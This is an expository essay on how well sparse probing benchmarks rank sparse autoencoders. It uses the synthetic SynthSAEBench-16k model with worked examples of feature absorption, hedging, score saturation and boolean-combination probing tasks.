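Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench-16k is a program that generates, without a language model, vectors that resemble activations. It builds them from features whose directions and firing are known exactly.

The program has 16,384 features, each with a direction in a 768-dimensional space. It draws the directions at random, scales them to length 1, and takes 100 optimisation steps to push them apart. There are more directions than dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular, and the model has superposition by design. The absolute cosine similarity between a direction and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, or an angle of about 81 degrees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

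Each feature has a target firing rate, which falls with the feature's index, steeply at first and then slowly, from 0.4 for the most frequent feature to 0.0005 for the rarest. This imitates the way a few words make up much of a text while most words are rare. The program draws a normally distributed score for each feature, and the feature fires if its score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.25 for a rate of 0.4 and 3.29 for a rate of 0.0005. The scores are weakly correlated, so some features fire together slightly more often than they would by chance. With the benchmark's settings, the correlation between two scores is typically about 0.05 in either direction.

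The program then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which belong to 128 trees. Each tree has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can fire only if its parent does, just as a feature for "golden retriever" should fire only when the one for "dog" does. Siblings are mutually exclusive, so if the draw selects several, the program keeps one at random. Both rules make features fire less often, and the program approximately compensates by raising the initial rates. For example, if a parent fires 10 percent of the time and each of its four children should fire 1 percent of the time, each child needs a 10 percent chance of firing when the parent fires. The program uses 13 percent to allow for the times when a sibling is kept instead.

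Every feature that fires receives a strength:

$$c_i = \max(0,\; \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i)$$

The average $\mu_i$ falls from 5.0 for the first feature to 4.0 for the last, $\sigma_i$ sets how much the strength varies, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution. Features that don't fire have strength 0. The program multiplies a child's strength by the ratio of its parent's current strength to the parent's average strength, so a strong "dog" produces a strong "golden retriever". The activation is then

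$$x = D^\top c + b$$

where the rows of $D$ are the feature directions, $c$ lists the strengths, and $b$ is a constant vector of length 0.5. An SAE trains on many such vectors $x$ and never receives $D$ or $c$.

A miniature version has four features in three dimensions and $b = (0, 0, 0.5)$:

| Feature | Direction | What the program draws | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | (1, 0, 0) | fires at 6, against an average of 5 | 6 |
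| Child A | (0, 1, 0) | fires at 4 and is kept | 4 × 6/5 = 4.8 |
| Child B | (0, 0, 1) | loses to child A | 0 |
| Unrelated feature | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | fires at 5 | 5 |

The activation is 6 × (1, 0, 0) + 4.8 × (0, 1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (0, 0, 0.5) = (9, 4.8, 4.5). Its component along child B's direction is 4.5, although child B is off. Most of this interference comes from the unrelated feature, whose overlap with child B is 0.8, far more than usual in the real benchmark. Activations there have an average length of 28, and spreading that over 768 dimensions gives interference of about $28/\sqrt{768}$, or 1, along any one direction. A feature that fires contributes 4 or 5, so it generally stands out from the interference.

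Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a dense probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features and obtained an average F1 of 0.974, whereas the latents of their best SAE reached about 0.88. In the synthetic model every feature exists and a linear classifier can read it, so the gap is due to the SAE. On a language model, such a gap might only mean that some concepts have no single feature.

### Two measures of a good dictionary

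With the true features available, it is possible to ask whether the latents have the right directions and whether they fire at the right times. GT-MCC (for "mean correlation coefficient") measures the directions. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different ground-truth feature so as to make the total similarity as large as possible, and GT-MCC is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \left| v_j^\top d_{m(j)} \right|$$

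Here $L$ is the number of latents, $v_j$ is the direction of latent $j$ scaled to length 1, and $m(j)$ is the feature paired with it. A perfect dictionary scores 1. Random directions would score at most about 0.15, because the nearest of 16,384 is usually no closer than that.

GT-F1 measures how closely the latents' firing matches the presence of known features. For each latent, the program finds the feature with the most similar direction and treats the latent's firing as a prediction that this feature is present. It calculates the F1 score of these predictions over many activations, then averages the scores over all latents.

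The two can disagree completely. Suppose there are two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of which fires on 100 of 1,000 activations, and two dictionaries with two latents each:

| Latent directions | Each latent fires on | GT-MCC | GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | its feature's 100 activations and 300 others | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) | exactly its feature's 100 activations | 0.8 | 1.0 |

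The first dictionary has perfect directions, but its latents fire far too often, giving a precision of 0.25. The second has tilted directions, but its latents fire exactly when they should. An SAE can get one right and the other wrong because it uses separate weights to detect a feature and to write its direction. Which dictionary is better depends on whether a researcher wants to know what the features are or when they occur.

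GT-F1 also allows several latents to be matched to the same feature. If both latents had the direction (1, 0) and fired exactly with the first feature, GT-F1 would be 1 even though the dictionary had missed the second feature. GT-MCC would be 0.5, because only one latent could be paired with the first feature.

GT-MCC and GT-F1 diverge in the same way for trained SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report averages over five training runs for SAEs with an L0 of 25. Standard ReLU SAEs had a GT-MCC of 0.604 and a GT-F1 of 0.556. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had a better GT-MCC of 0.693 but a worse GT-F1 of 0.446. Changing L0 can also move the two scores in opposite directions. When BatchTopK SAEs went from an L0 of 20 to 25, their GT-F1 fell from 0.818 to 0.732 while their GT-MCC rose slightly from 0.753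 to 0.757, since extra firing lowers precision but doesn't necessarily make the learned directions less accurate.

Reconstruction quality cannot replace either measure. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best, explaining 84 percent of the variance, but had the lowest GT-F1. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a different synthetic model, where three of their four architectures explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features.

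### The SAEs in the audit

For his audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench-16k. Each has 4,096 latents and was trained on 200 million activations. The SAEs cover five architectures: standard ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka, Matching Pursuit and JumpReLU, in which each latent learns its own threshold for firing. He trained each architecture at seven levels of L0, from 15 to 45 in steps of 5.

The resulting SAEs range in GT-MCC from 0.56 to 0.79. Each combination of architecture and L0 has only one training run. This was a weakness of some of the language-model experiments, but it matters less here because GT-MCC varies much less between runs than across the panel. In the five-run averages at L0 values of 20 and 25, the standard deviation between runs never exceeded about 0.003.

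Chanin added a perfect oracle, an SAE that he constructed instead of training. Its latents have the directions of the first 4,096 ground-truth features, and its encoder returns their exact strengths. It therefore scores 1 on both GT-MCC and GT-F1, so a sound benchmark should rank it at or near the top. He also included three deliberately damaged SAEs as controls. He left these and the oracle out of the main correlations so that such extreme cases couldn't produce a correlation by themselves.

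The SAEs have fewer latents than there are true features because researchers expect the same of SAEs for language models. An SAE with room for only a quarter of the features reduces its reconstruction error most by learning the frequent ones, so Chanin assumes that each SAE learns roughly the first 4,096. These are the in-dictionary features (he calls them "in-sae"), and the remaining 12,288 are out-of-dictionary ("out-of-sae").

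This assumption covers all 35 SAEs and is doubtful for some. In the earlier experiments with the same width and training budget, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted how many different features were the closest match of at least one latent. For Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 25, the count was 99.9 percent of the number of latents. For Matching Pursuit SAEs it was 83 percent, or about 3,400 features, so at least 700 of the first 4,096 features were not the closest match of any latent. A low score on an in-dictionary task may correctly show that an SAE lacks the feature, which the benchmark ought to detect. The assumption is riskier for the out-of-dictionary tasks, because some SAEs may have latents for features they were not expected to learn.

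The division also separates features that differ in other ways. The program assigns features to the trees level by level, starting with the most frequent, which produces this arrangement:

| Position in the hierarchy | Number of features | In-dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | all |
| Children | 512 | all |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | all |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | none |

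A difference between the in-dictionary and out-of-dictionary tasks may not come from the dictionary's coverage alone, because the two groups of features also differ in structure and frequency. Every in-dictionary feature belongs to a tree, while almost half of the out-of-dictionary features do not. The rest are great-grandchildren whose parents are all in-dictionary, so a latent for the parent carries some information about the child. About 34 features fire on an average activation, of which about 25 are in-dictionary. An average in-dictionary feature therefore fires on about 0.6 percent of activations, compared with about 0.07 percent for an average out-of-dictionary feature.

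### The 92 probing tasks

The tasks are synthetic counterparts of questions such as "is this text in French?". Each asks whether a feature, or a combination of two or three features, is firing on a given activation. Chanin included combinations because a human concept need not match a single feature: a model might represent "is the letter L" as separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. There are 92 tasks in five categories:

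| Category | Example from the audit |
|---|---|
| Single, in-dictionary | Is feature 1,347 firing? |
| Single, out-of-dictionary | Is feature 12,492 firing? |
| Boolean, in-dictionary | Are features 12 and 123 both firing, or is feature 1,037 firing? |
| Boolean, out-of-dictionary | Is feature 12,340 or feature 15,873 firing? |
| Boolean, mixed | Are features 2,143 and 15,873 both firing? |

The out-of-dictionary categories are negative controls. The SAE is not supposed to have learned those features, so a benchmark that gives an SAE a higher score for detecting them is measuring something other than the quality of the features it learned.

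For each run, the program generates 60,000 activations, and every task takes its examples from this pool. The program aims for 512 positives and 512 negatives to train the probe, and 1,500 of each to test it. A k-sparse logistic regression on the latents then produces the top-k accuracy. Chanin treats $k$ = 16 as the standard setting for these tasks but also reports results for smaller $k$. The language-model benchmark uses $k$ = 1, 2 or 5.

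Few features fire often enough to meet the targets. To get 2,012 positives in 60,000 activations, a feature must fire 3.4 percent of the time. At the average rates above, an in-dictionary feature would supply about 370 positives and an out-of-dictionary feature about 44. Unless the task generator mostly picked frequent features, many probes had much less data than the targets required, and the probes for out-of-dictionary features had the least.

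Finding enough positive examples is even harder for AND tasks. At the average rates, two independent features, one in-dictionary and one out-of-dictionary, would fire together about 0.3 times in 60,000 activations. The mixed example in the table is therefore probably only an illustration, and the usable mixed tasks must rely on OR, unusually frequent features or related features. Chanin had the same problem with another SAEBench metric and had to drop its out-of-dictionary tasks because the necessary features so rarely fired together.

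Balancing the classes means that guessing gives 50 percent accuracy however rare the feature is, but it also understates the effect of false alarms. For example, a latent might fire every time a feature does, and also on 1 percent of all other activations. If the feature fires on 0.6 percent of activations, the latent is 99.5 percent accurate on a balanced test. On the original mixture, only about 38 percent of its firings are correct, and its F1 is about 0.55. GT-F1 uses the original mixture, so an SAE can do well on the probing tasks and poorly on GT-F1 even if both are calculated correctly.

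Chanin generated the whole suite with three random seeds. Each seed produces new activations, new labels and a new choice of features, while the 35 SAEs stay the same. Averaging over the seeds reduces the risk that a result depends on which features happened to be chosen.

### When does the score pass?

The test is whether the probing score ranks the SAEs in the same order as their ground-truth quality. Chanin measures this with the Spearman correlation. If there are no ties among $n$ SAEs, and $r_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of SAE $i$, the formula is

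$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i r_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Suppose four SAEs have GT-MCC values of 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79, and top-k accuracies of 0.90, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.97. The two rankings differ only in that the top two SAEs are swapped, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Accuracies of 0.990, 0.991, 0.993 and 0.992 would give the same $\rho$, because it measures only how well the rankings agree, not whether the gaps in accuracy are large enough to be useful in practice.

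For the in-dictionary and mixed tasks, Chanin counts it as a success if the score correlates with either GT-MCC or GT-F1. For the out-of-dictionary tasks, the score should correlate with neither. He accepts either measure because they describe different aspects of quality and often peak at different values of L0. This is reasonable, but it gives the score two chances to pass, and passing on one measure doesn't show that the score correlates with the other. A benchmark that tracks only GT-MCC could give a higher score to the dictionary in the earlier example whose latents fire four times too often.

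With 35 independent SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and +0.33 would not differ significantly from zero at the usual 95 percent level. The real range is wider because the panel consists of five architectures at neighbouring L0 values, and SAEs of the same architecture resemble one another. For values of $k$ other than 16, Chanin used only the 15 SAEs with an L0 of 15, 25 or 45, which would widen the range to about ±0.52 even if they were independent.

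The benchmark could also pass this check only because its score and GT-MCC both depend on L0. In most of the architectures, GT-MCC rises gently with L0 or levels off. Probe scores may rise with L0 too, since the probe has more active latents to choose from. If so, the score and GT-MCC could rise together across the panel even if the probe were insensitive to the quality of the directions. Comparing architectures at the same L0 would help rule this out, but the main correlations pool all seven levels.

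This panel also cannot show why ReLU SAEs with hundreds of active latents did so well on Gemma-2-2B, because the panel's highest L0 is 45, less than twice the number of in-dictionary features that are firing.

### What the synthetic model leaves out

In SynthSAEBench-16k, every feature is a fixed direction and each activation is a sum of these directions. Some concepts in a language model may not work this way. The day of the week, for instance, could correspond to positions around a circle. The synthetic directions are also random, so related features are no closer together than unrelated ones, except by chance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that real dependencies between features are more complicated than trees and weak correlations. They also had to guess the number of features, the firing rates and the amount of superposition, because nobody knows these values for a language model.

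The synthetic tasks also leave out parts of the benchmark. Each synthetic example is a single activation, so the test does not cover the step that averages latents over a whole text. Its label is exact, unlike a label such as "positive review", which applies to a whole text even though many of the tokens have nothing to do with sentiment. No later layer uses the activations, so the synthetic model cannot be used to test whether a latent affects what a network does.

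Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower bound for SAEs, because an architecture that can't recover linear features when the data contain nothing else is unlikely to recover them in a language model. This argument applies only partly to metrics. If a metric can't rank SAEs correctly when the features are known, there is good reason to distrust it elsewhere. But a metric could also fail because of one of the arbitrary settings, and a metric that passes may still fail on real text, as Chanin says. He co-authored both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, so the two benchmarks and the audit are not independent of one another.

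To see how much the settings matter, he repeated the test on three variants of the model. One halves the firing rates, one multiplies them by 1.5, and one makes the strengths vary 2.5 times as much. Each variant has only five trained SAEs and one task seed. Five SAEs can be ordered in 120 ways, and 5 of those orders give a correlation of 0.9 or higher, so a result that high occurs by chance about 4 percent of the time. The variants can therefore show large changes in the benchmark's behaviour, but not small ones.

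## What do the single-feature tasks measure?

The simplest synthetic task is to predict whether one in-dictionary feature is firing on a given activation. If an SAE has found this feature, one of its latents fires exactly when the feature does, and a probe on that latent makes almost no mistakes. If the probe does worse than this at $k$ = 1, the cause is either the SAE or a bad choice of latent.

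Top-1 accuracy measures how well a single latent identifies the feature. If accuracy rises between $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 4, the SAE has spread information about the feature over a small group of latents. With human concepts, accuracy can also rise because the concept consists of several features. Top-16 accuracy is a much weaker test of the dictionary, since a probe with 16 weights can often reassemble a feature that the SAE has split up.

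### Absorption: a latent that misses some cases

Absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified in *A is for Absorption*, is one fault that spreads a feature over several latents. It occurs when a specific feature fires only if a more general one does, as "golden retriever" fires only with "dog". Ideally, both latents fire on a golden retriever, but the SAE can add the "dog" direction to the "golden retriever" latent and leave the "dog" latent off. This reconstructs the activation equally well with one fewer active latent.

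The sparsity penalty is lower when a single latent represents two features that fire together. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions $d_0$ and $d_1$ and both fire with strength 1. Two separate latents have values that add up to 2, while a single latent with the direction $(d_0 + d_1)/\sqrt{2}$ needs a value of only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to produce the same activation.

Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made one specific feature fire only when a more general feature did. The specific feature fired on 5 percent of activations and the general one on 25 percent. The latent for the general feature kept the correct direction but stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, so it missed a fifth of the activations that contained the general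 feature.

They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One latent in a Gemma Scope SAE detected tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as much as the S latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to that direction. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. The effect disappeared when they first removed the overlap with "starts with S", which is good evidence that the overlap was responsible. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

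Absorption lowers top-1 accuracy in a predictable way. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives,

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of positives detected} + \text{share of negatives rejected})$$

If the main latent misses a quarter of the positives and never fires on a negative, accuracy at $k$ = 1 is (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875. If a second latent fires on exactly the missing quarter, a probe on both is perfect. In the synthetic hierarchy a feature can have four children, so four latents might share the missing quarter equally. Each one that the probe includes then adds about three percentage points:

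| Latents that cover the missing quarter | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.969 | 1 |

At $k = 16$ both dictionaries look perfect, but a detector that used only the main latent would still miss a quarter of the cases.

Chanin and colleagues counted any rise above 0.03 in a probe's F1 from $k$ to $k+1$ as feature splitting, in which an SAE has separate latents for parts of a concept, such as capital and lowercase L. In the first row of the table, F1 rises from 0.857 to 1, so this rule would count the absorption as a split. On real text, the rule might miss absorption by a latent for a single word, because one word adds few positives. A synthetic single-feature task avoids mistaking absorption for splitting, since the feature has no parts to split into.

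Absorption can also be partial. Karvonen and colleagues manually found cases that the original measure missed, and extended the measure to cover main latents that still fire weakly and groups of latents that share the absorption. A probe may still detect a feature from a weak firing, so partial absorption can have little effect on top-1 accuracy.

Some in-dictionary features are more exposed to absorption than others. Feature 1,347 is a grandchild of a root, and if siblings have consecutive numbers, as in the audit's examples, its four children are all numbered above 4,096. An SAE that has learned only the first 4,096 features has no latents for those children, so they cannot absorb feature 1,347. Under the same numbering, only the first 992 features have any in-dictionary children. These are also the most frequent features and the most likely to have enough positive examples for a task.

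### Hedging: a latent that mixes features

The children of feature 1,347 fire only when it does and have no latents of their own, which can cause a different fault. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that when an SAE has no latent for a feature, it mixes part of that feature into the latent for a correlated one. This reduces the average reconstruction error but makes the latent's direction less accurate.

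Their smallest example has two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature fires alone on 20 percent of activations and together with the second on 5 percent, always with strength 1. Suppose the latent reads and writes along the same direction, $\cos\theta\, d_1 + \sin\theta\, d_2$. Its average squared error is then

$$0.20\,\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

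A latent that represents only the first feature has $\theta$ = 0 and an error of 0.050. The error is smallest when $\tan 2\theta = 2 \times 0.05 / 0.20$, which gives a $\theta$ of 13.3 degrees and an error of 0.038. At that angle, the second feature's component is 0.24 times as large as the first's. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained on these data, the ratio was about a quarter.

A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't remove the mixing in this example, because the second feature fires only when the first does, so mixing it into the latent never makes the latent fire more often. A strong enough penalty removed the mixing when the two features were only correlated. When the second feature usually fired without the first, the latent gained a negative component of the second feature.

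| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Only one for the two features |
| Required relation | One feature implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Usually worse | Usually better |
| Fault in the main latent | Doesn't fire on some positives | Responds partly to another feature |

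To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an existing latent had contained part of a feature that a new latent now represents, the existing latent's direction should shift along the new one's. These shifts were largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even at 65,536 latents they exceeded the level expected from random directions. The audit's synthetic SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, so they are likely to hedge.

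Mild hedging barely affects the probe. In the example above, the latent's value is 0.97 when the first feature fires alone and 1.20 when both fire, so it still detects the first feature perfectly. Even if the second feature could fire alone, the value would be only 0.23, which a threshold of 0.6 would reject.

Severe mixing lowers top-1 accuracy, but adding more latents to the probe can restore it. If latent A responds equally to features 1 and 2, a probe using only A can't distinguish feature 1 alone from feature 2 alone. If latent B responds equally to features 2 and 3, the probe can subtract B from A. The result is 1 for feature 1 alone and 0 for feature 2 alone, but features 1 and 3 cancel when they fire together, so the probe misses feature 1 in that case.

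Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but each of their smaller groups of latents acts like a narrow SAE and hedges more. Chanin and colleagues varied how much weight the smaller groups had in training on Gemma-2-2B, with ten training runs per setting. An intermediate weight gave better sparse probing scores than either a standard SAE or an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. This fits the idea that absorption and hedging both lower the score on language models, although changing the weights may also have affected other properties of the SAEs.

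### Why firing too often costs so little

Every probe learns a threshold from the labels, like the one that excluded the weak value of 0.23. A latent's value must be above this threshold to count as a "yes". Chanin uses this to explain why sparse probing doesn't penalise latents for firing too often.

In the earlier example, a latent fires on all 100 activations containing its feature and on 300 of the other 900. Counting every firing as a detection gives an F1 of 0.4 and a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Suppose the latent's value is about 4.5 when the feature is present and about 1 for the false alarms, which is roughly the level of interference in the synthetic model. A logistic regression with weight 4 and offset −11 predicts that the feature is present when the value is above 2.75. It gives a probability of 0.999 at 4.5 and 0.001 at 1, so its accuracy is 100 percent.

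This works only when the false alarms are weaker than the correct firings. If the latent fires just as strongly for another feature, no threshold can separate the two. A threshold can't recover missed positives either, because the latent's value there is zero, just as it is on most negatives. Top-1 accuracy is therefore much more sensitive to absorption than to weak extra firing. With more latents, other latents can fill in the missed positives, and the score becomes less sensitive to absorption too. (A probe on several latents has only one offset for their weighted sum, so it can't set a separate threshold for each.)

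### How well the score ranks the SAEs

Chanin found these correlations for the single in-dictionary tasks:

| Correlation of accuracy with | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GT-MCC (accuracy of directions) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| GT-F1 (accuracy of firing) | +0.31 | +0.46 | −0.22 |
| SAEs in the comparison | 15 | 15 | 35 |

All three correlations with GT-MCC are larger than chance would normally produce with this many independent SAEs, but none of the correlations with GT-F1 are. The tasks pass Chanin's criterion, which requires a correlation with only one of the two metrics.

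The score follows GT-MCC more closely, which is odd because a probe uses latent values, not the decoder directions that GT-MCC measures. The connection must be indirect. Training tends to improve the encoder and decoder together, and Chanin points out that extra firing barely lowers either the probe's score or GT-MCC.

Extra firing lowers GT-F1, which may explain the negative correlation at $k$ = 16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as L0 rises, latents detect more of their features' occurrences but also produce more false alarms. In four of the five architectures, the false alarms outweigh the gain and GT-F1 falls throughout the tested range. In Matryoshka SAEs, it peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 30. The extra detections improve a probe's accuracy, and many of the false alarms need not reduce it. At $k$ = 1, missed positives lower both GT-F1 and the probe's accuracy, which would push the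 correlation up. At $k$ = 16, other latents can compensate for the misses, which removes much of this shared effect.

The results on variants of the synthetic model cast doubt on the correlation with GT-MCC. At $k$ = 16 the correlation was +1.00 when features fired 1.5 times as often, +0.90 when their strengths varied more, and 0.00 when they fired half as often. Chanin attributes the zero to GT-MCC not moving steadily in one direction with L0 on that variant, rather than to a failure of calibration. But a score that tracked the quality of the directions should have followed GT-MCC both up and down. Each variant's SAEs covered a range of L0, so the high correlations on the other two may only show that accuracy and GT-MCC both rise with L0. Five SAEs per variant are too few to settle this.

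### Saturation

At $k$ = 16, almost every trained SAE scores above 0.99 on the single in-dictionary tasks, while GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. A dictionary whose directions are far from correct can therefore score within one percentage point of one whose directions are much better. On a full test set of 3,000 activations, an accuracy of 0.99 means 30 mistakes.

The correlation of +0.49 doesn't show this because it compares only ranks. Saturation probably helps explain why the correlation is lower at $k$ = 16 than at $k$ = 4, since small random errors can reorder nearly equal scores. The change of panel may also contribute, since the full panel includes intermediate L0 levels, where neighbouring SAEs are harder to rank. When Chanin added the oracle and the damaged SAEs to the panel, the correlation at $k$ = 16 rose to +0.58.

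Saturation is a less immediate problem on language models. At $k$ = 5, the two Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin reseeded scored between 0.80 and 0.87, well short of the ceiling. The remaining errors may come from the labels or the choice of concepts, so a better SAE might not remove them.

### Single latents compared with supervised probes

In *SynthSAEBench*, the latents of the best SAEs reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes reached 0.974. A high top-k accuracy is compatible with this gap because the two results measure different things.

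The F1 comparison scored each latent on its own, without a learned threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also kept the natural mixture of activations, in which a typical feature is almost always absent. The probing tasks instead allow up to 16 latents, learn the weights and threshold from labels, and balance the classes.

Balancing the classes makes false alarms look less serious, but not missed positives. The table compares two latents with the same F1 for a feature that fires on 0.6 percent of activations, the average for in-dictionary features:

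| Latent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses some positives, no false alarms | 1 | 0.786 | 0.88 | 0.893 |
| Detects all positives, some false alarms | 0.786 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

More than a fifth of the second latent's firings are false positives, but its balanced accuracy is almost perfect even before a probe adjusts the threshold.

The dense probes had an advantage in the F1 comparison. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for each probe and kept the one with the highest F1 on separate validation data, but they fixed every latent's threshold at zero. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may therefore come from the thresholds rather than from what the latents encode. Choosing each latent's threshold the same way would show how much of the gap the thresholds explain.

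## Why probe for AND and OR combinations of features?

In a single-feature task, the label matches one direction in the model exactly, but people don't choose their concepts to match a model's directions. If a model has separate features for capital and lowercase L, as in Chanin's example, a good dictionary needs two latents for a concept that covers both. A probe on either latent then misses some cases, even though both latents are correct. Chanin thinks many concepts probably do match a single feature, and the boolean tasks are meant for those that don't.

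The audit assumes that some concepts divide up this way but doesn't test this. The evidence has to come from real models, where concepts often spread over several latents, though the SAE may cause that spread rather than the model.

### Concepts that take several units to detect

Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem when probing neurons. If a probe on one neuron does poorly and a probe on several does well, the concept may be in superposition, or it may be a union or an intersection of features that each have their own neuron. "Is an athlete" looked like a union because they found separate neurons for the names of different kinds of athletes. These neurons fired more generally on text about a sport, and the one for hockey players seemed to respond to Canada, so an OR of them can detect athletes in a list of people but would be much less accurate on ordinary text.

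They also found neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive. They suggested that a model would more naturally combine these with a neuron for soccer than keep a special neuron for living female soccer players. They distinguished a union from superposition by looking at which neurons fire together. In a union only one fires for each athlete, while in superposition several do. This check can't distinguish an intersection from superposition, because an intersection's neurons also fire together.

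In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on sentences generated from a grammar, so that each sentence's voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain were known. One example is "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" (active, present, positive, science). They generated 382,884 sentences and trained several types of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most latents were informative about only one of the four concepts, but each concept depended on many latents.

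The measure behind the second result is called completeness. For each concept, it takes the share of a probe's total reliance that falls on each latent and calculates

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those shares, scaled to be 1 when all latents matter equally. If a concept depended equally on 10 latents out of 10,000, $H$ would be $\log 10 / \log 10{,}000 = 0.25$ and completeness would be 0.75. The measure can exaggerate the spread, because a probe with access to every latent may divide its weight among several that carry the same information.

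Mueller and colleagues ran a more direct test with k-sparse probes. For most types of SAE, adding latents kept improving the probe noticeably until it had about 10. This supports Chanin's premise, and the grammar may explain the result. A sentence counts as positive if it contains phrases such as "the innovative company", "praised" or "with remarkable success". If an SAE has a latent for each phrase, "positive sentiment" is an OR of many latents.

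But at least part of the spread in the number of latents comes from the SAE. With the same concepts, sentences and language model, the performance of probes on standard ReLU SAEs had still not levelled off between 10 and 50 latents. These SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half their latents active at a time on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.6 percent for TopK SAEs. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers only four concepts in a narrow kind of text. It also can't show how many features the model itself uses for each concept.

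### How a dictionary splits and merges concepts

The size of the dictionary matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier case in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. This feature splitting turns a concept that one latent could detect into an OR of three.

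Larger dictionaries can also merge features. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and represent a blue square with just one. Using one latent is sparser than using two, so the sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even though its "blue square" latent gives no information beyond "blue" and "square".

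Suppose all nine coloured shapes are equally common. The table gives the best accuracy on a balanced test, where guessing scores 0.5:

| Concept | Dictionary | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Six latents | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | Nine latents | 0.667 | 0.833 | 1 |
| Blue square | Six latents | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | Nine latents | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Blue" is a single latent in the small dictionary and an OR of three latents in the large one, while "blue square" is an AND in the small dictionary and a single latent in the large one. At $k$ = 1, the small dictionary will therefore score better on a benchmark with many concepts like "blue", and the large one will score better on a benchmark with many like "blue square", regardless of which dictionary is closer to the network's own features.

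Leask and colleagues looked for such merging in a real model by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents trained on GPT-2 small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It reconstructed the direction of a latent for Albert Einstein from several meta-SAE latents, including ones for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany and words starting with E. The meta-SAE's latents resembled those of SAEs of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that large dictionaries contain combinations of features that smaller ones represent separately.

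To test whether a latent's parts describe it well, Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, against 20 percent by chance. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong candidates were random latents, so a shared topic would often be enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. The rest may be what separates Einstein from other famous German scientists, in which case GPT-2 could have a feature for Einstein that merely overlaps with related ones.

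So the evidence supports using boolean tasks, but it doesn't show how often a human concept is a boolean combination of a model's own features. The synthetic benchmark doesn't measure this, because its features are fixed in advance.

### Which combinations a linear probe can express

A k-sparse probe can only add up weighted latent values and compare the sum with a threshold, which limits the combinations it can detect. Suppose a dictionary has perfect latents for features a, b and c, each with value 1 when its feature fires and 0 otherwise. These rules reproduce the labels exactly:

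| Label | Rule for answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| a OR b | a + b > 0.5 |
| a AND b | a + b > 1.5 |
| (a AND b) OR c | a + b + 2c > 1.5 |
| (a OR b) AND c | a + b + 2c > 2.5 |

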